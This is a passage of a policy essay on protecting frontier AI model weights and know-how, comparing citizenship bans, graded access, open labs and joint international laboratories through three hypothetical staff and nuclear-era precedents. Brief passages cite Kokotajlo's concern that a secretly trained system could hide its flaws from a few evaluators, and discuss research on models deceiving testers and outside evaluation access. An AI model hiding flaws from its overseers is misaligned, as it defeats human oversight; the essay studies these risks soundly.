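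If each of the facility's 15 administrators had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least one was corrupt would be about 1.5 percent, but the chance that at least two were would be about one in 10,000. These odds somewhat overstate the rule's benefit, because an intelligence service that has recruited one administrator can use that person to find a second, and an honest colleague may approve a request without reading it. The rule still greatly reduces the risk from a person acting alone, but it would not stop A from describing a training method from memory.

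### A, B and C under graded access

The facility protects its weights at about SL3, so the task force's scheme would require it to do more than it does now. The sensitivity levels for A and B in the table are estimates based on the general descriptions in the draft.

| | A, Chinese citizen who designs training methods | B, British evaluator | C, US-born administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khawam and Schnabel | Contacts review | Contacts review | Deepest vetting |
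| SL5 Task Force | Probably SenL-3 or SenL-4 | Probably SenL-3 | SenL-5 |
| Export law | License for any controlled technology, and no weapons-related evaluations | Exceptions for partner countries may apply | No limits |

C gets the deepest scrutiny under both schemes. C must disclose finances and foreign ties and answer questions about debts. Under the SL5 draft, the facility interviews C and C's references, rescreens C about once a year and keeps a second person present when C works on the machines that hold the weights. Under the GATE Act, by contrast, C would be admitted without having to answer any questions.

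A keeps the job, reports foreign contacts and probably gives advance notice of visits to Wuhan. The facility learns about A's parents from the disclosure form, and at SenL-4 it also interviews A. Under the citizens-only rule, it would have learned about them and then turned A away.

The scheme is an awkward fit for B. B works for a foreign government, so a duty to report foreign contacts would cover every conversation B has at the office. The British government has also vetted B more thoroughly than a private employer could. The facility could reasonably accept that clearance, much as section 126.18 of the ITAR accepts one from a company's own government, and limit B to the evaluation.

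### Jobs that blur into one another

AI researchers often work outside their job descriptions. Someone who designs a training method may also debug the computing cluster it runs on, test the resulting model, and study its weights to find out why it misbehaves. Thiergart and colleagues list this last kind of work, known as interpretability, with training and fine-tuning as tasks that need direct access to weights. If most researchers occasionally need access to everything, grading by role could put most of them at the top level.

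Supporters can answer that a facility should grade permissions rather than job titles. An administrator can look up whether an account can copy the weights file. A facility can also change how people work. Under the draft, researchers write code outside the isolated area that holds the weights, and only tested and signed code runs inside it.

This answer works for weights but not for the scattered insights that RAND described, because no system records what a researcher learns from a colleague's remark at lunch. For know-how, graded access would in practice mean moderate vetting for nearly every researcher. That is still very different from excluding Chinese researchers, but it is less precise than the five levels suggest.

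### Narrow areas that grow

The Corson panel had already seen a narrow area grow. Congress had ordered a list of militarily critical technologies to guide export controls, and by 1982 it ran to about 700 pages. Part of it was secret, so some of the exporters who needed it couldn't read it. The panel judged it useless as a guide for controlling scientific communication and asked for drastic cuts. Such lists tend to grow because officials can expect blame if something they left off leaks, but rarely get into trouble for adding an unnecessary entry.

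The highest level in the SL5 draft, SenL-5, could grow in a similar way. Staff develop models on the protected network, and all access points to that network are in Red Zones. Anyone below SenL-5 needs a continuous escort there. If the invented facility adopted this rule, its 15 custodians would have to escort 400 researchers, or about 27 each. Managers would soon ask to raise the researchers to SenL-5, which would then include hundreds of people instead of 15. The task force could avoid this by letting SenL-4 staff work unescorted in areas with no route to the weights.

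Expanding access controls costs a company more than adding to a list costs the government office that maintains it. Rescreening 15 custodians every 13 months means about 14 cases a year, while rescreening 400 means about 370. The company also pays people's salaries while they wait for clearance. The Corson panel recommended requiring the government to record and tabulate each restriction it placed on research. A company could similarly tell its board every year how many people it has at each level and why the number rose.

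### Contacts as a stand-in for nationality

Almost every Chinese citizen has continuing contact with Chinese nationals, such as their parents. A review that counts such contact against people could exclude most of the people the senators want to exclude. It could also exclude Chinese Americans, whom the GATE Act does not cover because they are US citizens.

Some academics have raised a similar worry about Pentagon research grants, according to C4ISRNET's *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (2026). They feared that automated screening would repeat the China Initiative, in which the first Trump administration charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists and then dropped nearly all the charges. David Cattler, who until September 2025 led the agency that vets clearance applicants, told the outlet that such tools should support human analysts,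 who have to assess context and intent.

Khawam and Schnabel want access to depend on a person's contacts and conduct wherever the law allows. Under this approach, a foreign contact prompts a review, whereas a nationality ban excludes people without one. A researcher who calls her parents in China every week but has no financial ties there could pass, while a US-born engineer with an undisclosed business partner in Shenzhen could fail. But this works only if the reviewer treats ordinary family contact as normal. Section 126.18 presumes that such contact poses a risk, so a facility that borrows its list of contacts should leave out that presumption. Nationality would still decide some cases, because the ITAR's policy of denial would keep A out of weapons-related work regardless of what a review of A's contacts found.

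The harder problem is that the facility can't verify A's answers about China, where a private employer has even fewer sources than government investigators do. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5.

Supporters of grading can reply that their scheme doesn't need to judge A perfectly, because it limits what A can reach and gives A a way to report trouble. If an official visits A's parents, A can tell the security team before the official demands anything. Whether A does so depends on what A expects to happen next. The draft calls for protective steps, such as suspending access, when signs of risk appear, and the visit is clearly such a sign. If the facility suspends A for reporting it, the next researcher whose parents are visited will probably keep quiet.

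## The case for keeping laboratories open

Even with graded access, hundreds of people at the facility know something secret, and each has a reason to keep quiet about it if a foreign official visits their parents. Advocates of open laboratories would rather have fewer secrets. They argue that knowledge spreads whatever a laboratory does to contain it, that the leader gains more from working fast than it loses through leaks, that outsiders find errors insiders miss, and that suspicion drives away the people who produced the lead. The classic versions of these arguments come from physicists who had worked on nuclear weapons.

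### Bohr's open world

After the Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943, the British government brought him into the Anglo-American bomb project. A rule admitting only cleared citizens would have kept him out. In a July 1944 memorandum, he warned President Roosevelt that a "perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage from the weapon unless countries agreed to control it. Bohr's *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950) made this memorandum and two later ones public.

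In 1945 Bohr predicted that simpler production methods would soon let any large industrial country build atomic weapons, so secrecy could delay other countries but couldn't protect anyone for long. The countries that had built the bomb first had information everyone else wanted, and he thought they should use that advantage to propose full mutual openness, including about military preparations. He thought the offer would help even if another government refused it, because refusing would show that it feared scrutiny.

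Niels Bohr's June 1950 open letter to the United Nations gives only limited support for one laboratory opening its doors on its own. Bohr wanted universal access to scientific discoveries together with international control of every major technical enterprise, and a country that disclosed everything unilaterally would have given away what he hoped to trade. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1964 that Bohr understood an open world would be out of character for the Soviet Union, and had therefore wanted to approach its government early, while it was still an ally. By the time of the letter, the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb and had much less reason to bargain. *On the publication of Niels Bohr's "Open Letter to the United Nations"* (Suvorov, 1985) reports that the letter first appeared in Russian in October 1985.

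### Seitz's estimate of how long secrets last

The case for one country opening up alone is clearer in a report by the Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Pentagon. The physicist Frederick Seitz led its nine-member Task Force on Secrecy, which included Edward Teller, who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb. The members guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for about five years on average, and advised the Pentagon not to count on more than one year for vital information. They had no data for either figure. Their main example was the hydrogen bomb, which Britain and China soon developed despite costly secrecy in both the United States and the Soviet Union.

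They also thought secrecy might sometimes keep information from friends better than from enemies, because determined spies get past barriers that stop law-abiding colleagues.

The task force gave examples of openness helping the leading country. The American lead in microwave electronics and computing grew after the government released its wartime research in 1946. Work on civilian nuclear reactors sped up after declassification in the mid-1950s, and the members doubted that transistors would have developed as well without open research. These examples are all successes chosen by people who already favored openness, and the reactor declassification also sped up work abroad.

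Some members leaned toward complete openness, but the group concluded that the country would not accept it. They suggested that the Pentagon could cut its classified scientific and technical information by as much as 90 percent. Research and most early development would be open, and the classification of everything else would normally expire within one to five years. Secrecy would concentrate on the "blueprint" stage, meaning detailed designs and special manufacturing techniques.

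The task force noted that laboratories doing highly classified work were finding it increasingly hard to attract the most brilliant people. One member predicted that if this continued for another decade, American weapons research would be little better than mediocre. The report gives no recruitment figures, and in 1970 opposition to the Vietnam War would have kept many academics away from weapons work whatever the secrecy rules were. The members blamed scientific isolation, which differs from suspicion. A researcher who can't publish may still feel trusted, but one with a security file on their foreign relatives probably does not. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) similarly predicts, also without figures, that strict security could put off top AI researchers used to Silicon Valley's open culture.

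### What a year of secrecy is worth

After 1945, scientists who opposed secrecy often said that the only real secret was that an atomic bomb could work, and that the bombing of Hiroshima had revealed it. Replying to a reader in *Why spy?*, the historian Wellerstein (2015) pointed out that this argument assumes secrecy is meant to preserve a monopoly forever. Generals such as Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted to delay rivals and raise their costs, and a secret that eventually gets out can still do both.

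The acceptable risk of a leak depends on how long secrecy would delay rivals. In the graded access example, A's $20 million advantage justified a risk of up to one in 100 of a $2 billion leak. Suppose the $2 billion comes from five years of secrecy, at $400 million a year. If rivals will find the methods within a year anyway, a leak costs at most $400 million, and the acceptable risk rises to one in 20. But if nearly all the value comes in the first year, as Aschenbrenner's argument about short leads implies, the acceptable risk stays close to one in 100.

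Aschenbrenner's case for accepting a 10 percent slowdown to keep secrets leaves out how fast the rival moves on its own. Suppose the leader is six months ahead. If it works openly, the rival copies everything and stays six months behind. If the leader instead accepts the slowdown and leaks nothing, a rival that can manage 80 percent of the leader's full speed will be 8.4 months behind after two years, while one that can manage 95 percent will be only 4.8 months behind. Secrecy therefore increases the lead over a rival that depends on copying but reduces it over one that is nearly as good. Assuming that the open leader keeps its six months favors openness, because a rival that copied everything and added its own ideas could catch up.

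China's AI companies are close behind their American competitors. On June 16, 2026, four days after the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, the Chinese company Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model available at the time according to *Zhipu Doubles Down on Open Access as Beijing Considers Closing the Door* (Park, 2026). Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones range from a few months (*MIT Technology Review Examines Debate Over Open-Weight AI Models*, 2026) to six to twelve months (*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026). A short lag supports the claim that abilities spread, but it doesn't show how much of the followers' speed comes from copying.

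### Outside checks on secret models

Companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and sometimes never release them. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by the evaluator METR, argues that testing a model only before its public release misses the dangers of internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at the evaluator Apollo Research, argues that companies will deploy the most advanced systems internally first, and that rules for this stage are missing.

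Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest version of the argument in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an April 2025 essay from the AI Futures Project. By AGI he means AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expects that the first company to build AGI will keep it secret for months, for fear of rivals, public anger and a government shutdown. A few dozen people would have to judge whether the system was trustworthy, and a similar number of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to act on. Officials would hesitate to bring in outside experts because any of them could leak the secret, so a system that hid its flaws would have to fool only these few people.

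Kokotajlo used to think openness would make the race between developers worse. He changed his mind because he now thinks rivals are racing about as hard as they can anyway, and expects the Chinese government to use spies to learn what American companies are doing. If he is right, secrecy mainly keeps the information from the American public and from scientists who could help.

He wants companies to publish what their internal models can do, along with a safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe) that employees could criticize in public. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to the internal models, and he estimates that this openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the safety problem. He would still keep the weights away from terrorists. His argument therefore supports admitting more people like B, but not publishing the file that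 C looks after.

Reporting from November 2026 supports and complicates his argument. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that more than two dozen sources said the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast, and that some staff feared the strongest models could never be safe to release. If companies never release those models, outsiders won't be able to study them in the ordinary way. But insiders have already noticed the danger, so outside scrutiny might help mostly by making it harder for executives to ignore them.

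Openness also helps rivals correct their mistakes. If Fermi had published his graphite measurement in 1940, Bothe might have found the error in his own. That would have been a serious harm in a weapons race, but helping a rival fix AI safety mistakes is mostly a benefit. An American company should want Chinese developers to discover a hidden flaw in their own model before they rely on it. Findings about how models deceive their testers, or how to detect this, are therefore among the best things for a secretive company to publish.

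### Publishing a finding and releasing a tool

Some researchers want companies to release the models themselves. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that some interpretability and alignment research needs direct access to a model's weights, which a company's ordinary interface doesn't provide. Outsiders with the weights can also check a developer's claims about its model. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI told Turing Post that open models will be "the engine for the next ten years of AI research", although he doesn't expect them ever to catch up with closed ones. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest reason for open models is to prevent a concentration of power.

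Companies also argue for openness. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI, to the July letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), the signatories concede that a developer can't control weights after release and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI and that defenders need models of comparable ability.

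The strongest objection is that weights differ from the knowledge Bohr and Seitz wrote about. A reader has to understand a published theorem and do further work before it can hurt anyone, but copied weights are a working tool that a person can use without understanding them. A little further training can also remove the developer's safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that researchers have done this to a closed model too, through its fine-tuning service. A company can shut down such a service, but it can't recall weights that have been copied.

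Weights are also a poor way to share a discovery. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that an open-weight release can leave the model's data and development history opaque. A paper describing a training method shares the research but not the model, and its readers still need computing power and data to benefit. The arguments from the history of science therefore support publishing methods much more strongly than publishing weights.

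A company can give security firms early access to a model while keeping the weights, so defenders' needs don't settle the question in favor of release. AI Frontiers proposed doing this in the months before a public launch, so that defenders could find and fix vulnerabilities first. Lambert's best reply is that a company choosing its own defenders will overlook many of them, probably including the IT departments of small hospitals.

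Few people in this dispute defend a single rule for every model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that some models could enable serious misuse if their weights were open, and that others could hinder science or concentrate power if they stayed closed. Anthropic said in July that it wasn't seeking a ban on open weights and wanted safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Testing would decide more cases as models' abilities grow. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, written after the July letter, reported that the industry expected open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

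### Which arguments hold for which asset

The four arguments for openness apply unevenly to the facility's weights, insights and evaluations.

| Argument | Model weights | Algorithmic insights | Dangerous capability evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge spreads anyway | Rivals can match the abilities later but can't rediscover the file | Strong for general ideas, weaker for detailed recipes | Holds for test methods, less for the dangerous answers |
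| Speed is worth more than secrecy | Weak, since few people need the file | Strong if rivals are nearly as good | Little effect |
| Outsiders find errors | Holds, and some research needs the weights themselves | Holds, especially for safety methods | Strong |
| Suspicion drives people away | Weak, since it affects about 15 people | Strong, since it affects about 400 | Matters because specialists are scarce |

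Seitz's task force would probably have seen a general idea for a better training method as similar to the early research it wanted to open. It would probably have seen the exact settings, data mixtures and fixes that make the method work at full scale as closer to the manufacturing techniques it wanted to protect. An open laboratory that followed its advice would publish the idea, keep the details secret, and set a date for releasing them.

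The task force also wanted to restrict information about major weaknesses in working weapons, particularly until somebody had fixed them, as long as secrecy didn't stop people from noticing or repairing them. The same rule suits evaluations well. The facility could publish how it tested a model and how badly the safeguards failed, but withhold the questions that got a useful answer about a weapon.

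### Three people at an open facility

A benefits most when the facility publishes its general ideas. A can then discuss them with former classmates in Beijing without breaking a rule, and an official who visits A's parents has less to ask for. This reduces the incentive to coerce A in a way that neither a citizenship rule nor graded access does, though some incentive would remain because A would still know the newest recipes.

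Under Kokotajlo's proposal, B would come back with colleagues. Many outside researchers would work through a monitored interface instead of making long visits to the building, and B could publish criticism of the facility's safety case. The facility would still control the answers B gets from a model with reduced safeguards, since those are the part of an evaluation that could help someone build a weapon.

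None of the four arguments justifies trusting C alone with the weights. If the facility released the weights, C would have nothing left to steal, but everyone else would have the model. If it keeps them private, it should investigate C and require a second person in the server room, just as it would under graded access.

The hardest decisions would concern A's work, because somebody has to judge when a general idea becomes a set of usable instructions. The people best able to judge this are researchers like A, who also have the most to gain from publishing.

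## The case for a jointly run international laboratory

Publishing a training method gives it to everyone, including rivals. A few governments could instead run one laboratory together, staff it with each other's scientists and share what its models can do, while limiting who has access to the most dangerous technology. Bohr had hoped for a much larger arrangement that included the Soviet Union. Most of today's supporters would begin with countries that already trust one another.

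One reason for countries to share a laboratory is cost. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. They projected that the largest training run would cost $6.6 billion by 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025. A mid-sized country that can't afford this has to use foreign models, and their owners can cut off its access. Seven months after they wrote this, the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide.

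Supporters also think that sharing a laboratory's profits and control reduces theft, because a government with a share in both gains less by spying on it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would extend some of the profits even to non-members, as long as they stopped training frontier models. The paper calls its proposal tentative and lists the main drawback, that more participants "could make infosecurity harder". Every new member brings people whom the other members did not vet.

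### Three designs for a shared laboratory

Abecassis and colleagues want a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with strong AI research but too little money or computing power to reach the frontier alone. It would have a few core facilities, fewer than it has members, and would regularly share research findings among them. They argue that the partnership could recruit well because 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes a Canadian who has worked in California for 20 years, so it measures how many people the partnership could try to attract, not how many would come.

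They have no rule for vetting staff, and they leave the founders to decide whether to license the models, host them centrally or release them openly. They expect members with different interests to find it hard to agree on withholding the technology, and they count this as an advantage because it would spread the benefits. It is also a security risk, because a joint laboratory's weights may get out by committee decision as well as by theft.

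Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025), in *Building CERN for AI*, pay more attention to security. The European institution they propose would include the UK, Switzerland and Canada from the start and cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years. It would sort research programs into two security tiers. Universities and companies across Europe could work on the lower tier, while in-house teams at a central site would handle research with dangerous uses. Partners' access would depend on how much the institution trusted them and what clearance they held. The founders would specify beforehand which advances in AI capability would trigger wider clearances and stricter vetting, so that nobody would have to invent the rules in a crisis.

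Under their plan, the institution would release its early models openly and license the weights of riskier ones to approved firms. For the most dangerous models, it would keep the weights and only answer customers' queries. The licensing stage needs the most care, because every licensed firm would have its own copy of the weights and its own equivalent of Engineer C.

The Forethought proposal is for a much more powerful project, which would aim to build AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The proposal is modeled on Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global satellite communications network. The founders would be the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus countries essential to making chips, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. One or more existing companies would develop the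 AI. Half the computing power would be in the United States, and leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut the data centers down.

Forethought proposes encrypting the weights and giving each founding country a piece. If all nine countries joined, six would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. This is partly meant to stop the United States from taking the model for itself, so the scheme treats the host government as a possible insider threat. But the weights have to be decrypted for the model to run, at least in the memory of the chips that run it, so the split protects the stored copy much better than the one in use.

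The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to win any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions, such as releasing weights, would need two-thirds of the votes. Forethought's outline also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree, but its draft treaty leaves this condition out. Companies could buy shares from the 23 percent set aside for later investors, but company shares carry no votes. If companies bought all 23 percent, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 percent of the votes, and under the draft treaty it could then make major decisions alone too.

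| Proposal | Staff vetting | Custody of weights | Power of the host country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abecassis and colleagues | No rule | Founders decide | Members share control of a few core sites |
| Petropoulos and colleagues | Access by trust and clearance, with triggers for stricter vetting | Open, then licensed, then kept in-house as risk grows | Member states govern together, with votes partly weighted by investment |
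| Forethought | No rule | Encrypted pieces held by the founders | United States has 52 percent of votes and half the computing power |

Europe has started a smaller version. On December 2, 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). It combines public computing power with private money for a nonprofit laboratory. Private partners have committed €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

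That is about a thirtieth of what Petropoulos and colleagues thought necessary. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* concludes that no coalition of middle powers can match the more than $700 billion that five American companies expected to spend on capital projects in 2026. A joint laboratory without the United States may therefore have less worth stealing, at least at first. One that includes the United States would have far more to protect and would face the problem that ended the first experiment of this kind.

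### British scientists at Los Alamos

In August 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Quebec to combine their countries' work on the atomic bomb. Scientists from Britain began arriving at Los Alamos that December, and about twenty eventually worked there. They joined the laboratory's ordinary divisions instead of forming a separate team, and several led groups. The Americans kept them out of Hanford, the site in Washington State that produced plutonium.

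General Groves accepted the British government's assurance that it had investigated each member of the British mission, without having the Americans repeat the checks. Many members were refugees from continental Europe. Britain rushed through the naturalization of the Austrian-born physicist Otto Frisch so that he could join, and the Americans made an exception to let Joseph Rotblat join as a Polish citizen. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born member whom the British had cleared, passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

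The United States had already ended the exchange when the FBI identified Fuchs as a spy in September 1949. The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on August 1, 1946, barred the government from sharing atomic information with other countries. News earlier that year that a British physicist in Canada had spied for Moscow had hardened opinion in Congress. But most members didn't know about the Quebec agreement, which Roosevelt and Churchill had kept secret, even though Britain had relied on it when it sent its best people to the project.

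A public treaty would be harder to break, but Congress can override it in US law by passing a later statute. Splitting the weights among the founders would be a better safeguard, because the partners would still hold their shares if the host went back on the agreement.

The British kept what they had learned after the United States cut them off. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the team that tested Britain's first bomb in 1952. The two countries resumed close cooperation in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb. This suggests that a member of a joint AI laboratory should expect to lose control of any algorithmic insight it shares, even if the partnership later ends, though it can still withhold model weights it hasn't handed over.

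### Urenco and A. Q. Khan

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany built a more durable partnership around the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that can enrich uranium for power stations or bombs. They signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970, and Urenco, the company they set up, still runs enrichment plants in all three countries. The governments agreed on common principles for security, but each applied them to the firms and workers on its own territory.

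In May 1972 FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm and subcontractor to Urenco's Dutch partner, hired Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist with a doctorate from Leuven in Belgium. Dutch security officials approved him for less sensitive work. They knew that he had lived in Europe for about a decade, had married into a Dutch family and said he wanted to become a Dutch citizen.

Despite the limits on his clearance, he visited the Almelo plant soon after starting the job. In 1974 he spent 16 days there helping to translate documents on an advanced German centrifuge into Dutch, because he read German well and the work was urgent. Through his job he also learned which European companies supplied the parts. This was almost as useful as the drawings, since a country with a design still has to find someone to make the components.

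Frits Veerman, a photographer at FDO who shared an office with Khan, later said that he had seen centrifuge drawings in Khan's home and warned his managers, who did nothing. By October 1975 Dutch officials were suspicious enough that the firm moved Khan away from centrifuge work, but nobody arrested him. He left for Pakistan that December and did not come back. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister at the time, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch to let Khan go so that it could watch him. Lubbers was recalling events from thirty years earlier, but his account would explain why Khan was transferred and not arrested.

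A Dutch court convicted Khan in 1983 of trying to obtain secrets by letter, and an appeal court overturned the conviction because the authorities had not served the summons properly. Pakistan used the centrifuge designs to enrich uranium for its bombs, and Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

The Khan case is a problem for supporters of graded access, because Khan had a low clearance and his managers ignored it when they needed a translator. It also shows how a partnership can put a secret where its owner can't protect it. Germany had developed the most advanced machine Khan read about, and lost control of it through a Dutch subcontractor that no German official supervised.

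### Machines the operators can't open

Urenco's later partnerships shared less. The company moved its centrifuge design and manufacturing into a separate business, Enrichment Technology Company, and in 2006 the French nuclear group Areva bought half of it. Areva wanted the machines for a new plant in southern France, but despite its half ownership it received them as sealed units, without access to the design secrets. Urenco's plant in New Mexico uses the same arrangement. Enrichment Technology's staff assemble and install the centrifuges, which run for decades without repair, and operators leave failed machines in place.

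This is the strongest precedent for sharing a facility's benefits without sharing all its technology. France already had nuclear weapons, so nobody feared it would use the designs to build a first bomb. The three Urenco governments still sealed the machines, because each additional person who understood them might leak the designs, as A. Q. Khan had.

A joint AI laboratory could do something similar by letting members use a model over a network while the weights stayed on machines that no member could open. But a member that collected enough of the model's answers could use them to train its own model, whereas a buyer of enriched uranium can't learn from it how to build a centrifuge. The French can also measure the enrichment of the uranium that comes out, but a government can't easily tell from a model's answers whether somebody has hidden a flaw in it. A country that joined to avoid depending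 on foreign models would still depend on whoever controlled access to the machines.

### Why CERN's openness is hard to copy

European politicians usually mention the example of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Its founding convention, which twelve countries signed in 1953, provides that CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and that it will publish its results or make them generally available. CERN can therefore admit almost anyone. Soviet physicists worked with it during the Cold War. When it ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in November 2024, it excluded people by institution, so Russian physicists employed elsewhere could stay.

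Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* presents CERN as "a proven blueprint for ambitious scientific collaboration" and praises how well its networks pass knowledge between institutes, research groups and companies. At an AI facility that trains models near the frontier, that flow of knowledge is the main security problem.

CERN could promise to avoid weapons research because its founders could separate particle physics from bomb-making. An AI laboratory would struggle to make the same promise, because a general model that becomes better at programming also becomes better at breaking into computers. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that neither CERN nor the Manhattan Project fits a technology whose main uses will probably be commercial. Petropoulos and colleagues borrowed CERN's name for their proposal, but its upper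 security tier would exclude most outside collaborators. An institution that worked only on safety research and small models could be as open as CERN, and the lower tier of their proposal would operate in roughly that way.

### Outside evaluators inside companies

American companies already share limited access with nonprofits, though not with foreign governments. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Instead, it would show the evidence to outsiders and let them report their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees received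 company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices.

METR can publish without Anthropic's consent, but Anthropic can require it to redact non-public information. The earlier terms were stricter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on a single internal document, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, though it redacted nothing.

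With wider access, the redactions became much heavier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its broad conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the removal, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but readers have to take most of the reasons for its conclusions on trust.

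The arrangement can still lead to public disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company that controlled publication would have had a strong reason to leave out that disagreement.

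In mid-November OpenAI announced similar agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Uranium enrichment offers a close parallel. In the early 1980s, countries with centrifuge technology and the International Atomic Energy Agency agreed that inspectors could enter centrifuge halls with about two hours' notice, but limited what they could examine there. This allowed inspectors to check, without learning how to build a centrifuge, that nobody was making bomb material. AI evaluators find it harder to avoid learning secrets. METR was trying to determine how fast the company's research was moving, and the best evidence was the research itself. METR also works at both OpenAI and Anthropic,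 so a spy among its staff might learn about two competitors. Using company laptops and limiting the scope of evaluations reduce that risk, but the companies still depend on METR to choose its people well.

### How one careless member exposes the others

Under mutual recognition of vetting, each member investigates its own people and the others accept the result. NATO works largely this way, with common minimum standards. In 2008 Estonia arrested Herman Simm, a former head of security at its defense ministry. He had been responsible for protecting NATO secrets and had passed many of them to Russia. The other members had relied on clearances from a system he helped to run.

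A secret shared among several countries is more likely to leak than if only the least careful of them held it, because the others can leak it too. Suppose nine countries share an unpublished training method. Each of eight countries has a 1 percent chance that somebody it vetted leaks the method in a given year, and the ninth has a 20 percent chance. The chance of a leak from any of them is about 8 percent without the ninth country and about 26 percent with it.

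Splitting a secret reverses this. If all nine were as careless as the worst one, and a thief needed six of the nine encrypted pieces, the chance of losing six in the same year would be about 0.3 percent, compared with an 87 percent chance that at least one of the nine would leak a method they all knew. The calculation assumes that the failures are independent, and a state that attacked all nine at once would have a better chance. Even so, a joint laboratory can protect stored weights much more easily than insights, because nobody can split an insight into pieces that are useless on their own.

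Members could instead create a single security office with the power to reject any member's candidate. Governments may object, since the office would need to see files on their citizens and could refuse a respected scientist without explaining why. But without this power, each member would have to accept the others' vetting mistakes. Of the three proposals, only the one from Petropoulos and colleagues includes even the beginnings of such an office, a director of security who would help enforce the institution's safety rules.

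### A, B and C in a joint laboratory

If the invented facility became the American site of Forethought's project, B would gain the most. The UK would be a founding member, so B would represent one of the owners instead of working there as a guest, and British vetting would count. B would also be the most exposed to a change in US policy. If Congress or the Commerce Department cut off foreigners, B would lose access, as the British did in 1946, and London's only leverage would be the treaty and the UK's piece of the weights.

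C could no longer copy a usable model from storage without pieces from at least five other countries. C could still reach the machines where the decrypted model runs, so the two-person rule would remain necessary there. The second person could come from a different member country, so a spy recruited by one government would need an accomplice whom another government had vetted.

A's position depends on who does the vetting. Forethought would encourage China to join, but only as an ordinary member, and a security office dominated by Americans might refuse A for the reasons the senators gave. Under mutual recognition, A could take a job with a Canadian partner, pass a Canadian check and return to the same desk. Whether that would be a good result depends on whether the Canadians had looked carefully at A's contacts and the pressure on A's parents, or only at how long A had lived in Toronto.

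## Who the spies were, from Los Alamos to the AI companies

A ban on foreign staff makes sense only if foreigners betray laboratories far more often than citizens do. Eighty years of cases give some evidence on this, but the cases are few, the famous ones are not a random sample, and courts have settled only some of them. Two of the people below have so far only been accused.

### Four spies in the Manhattan Project

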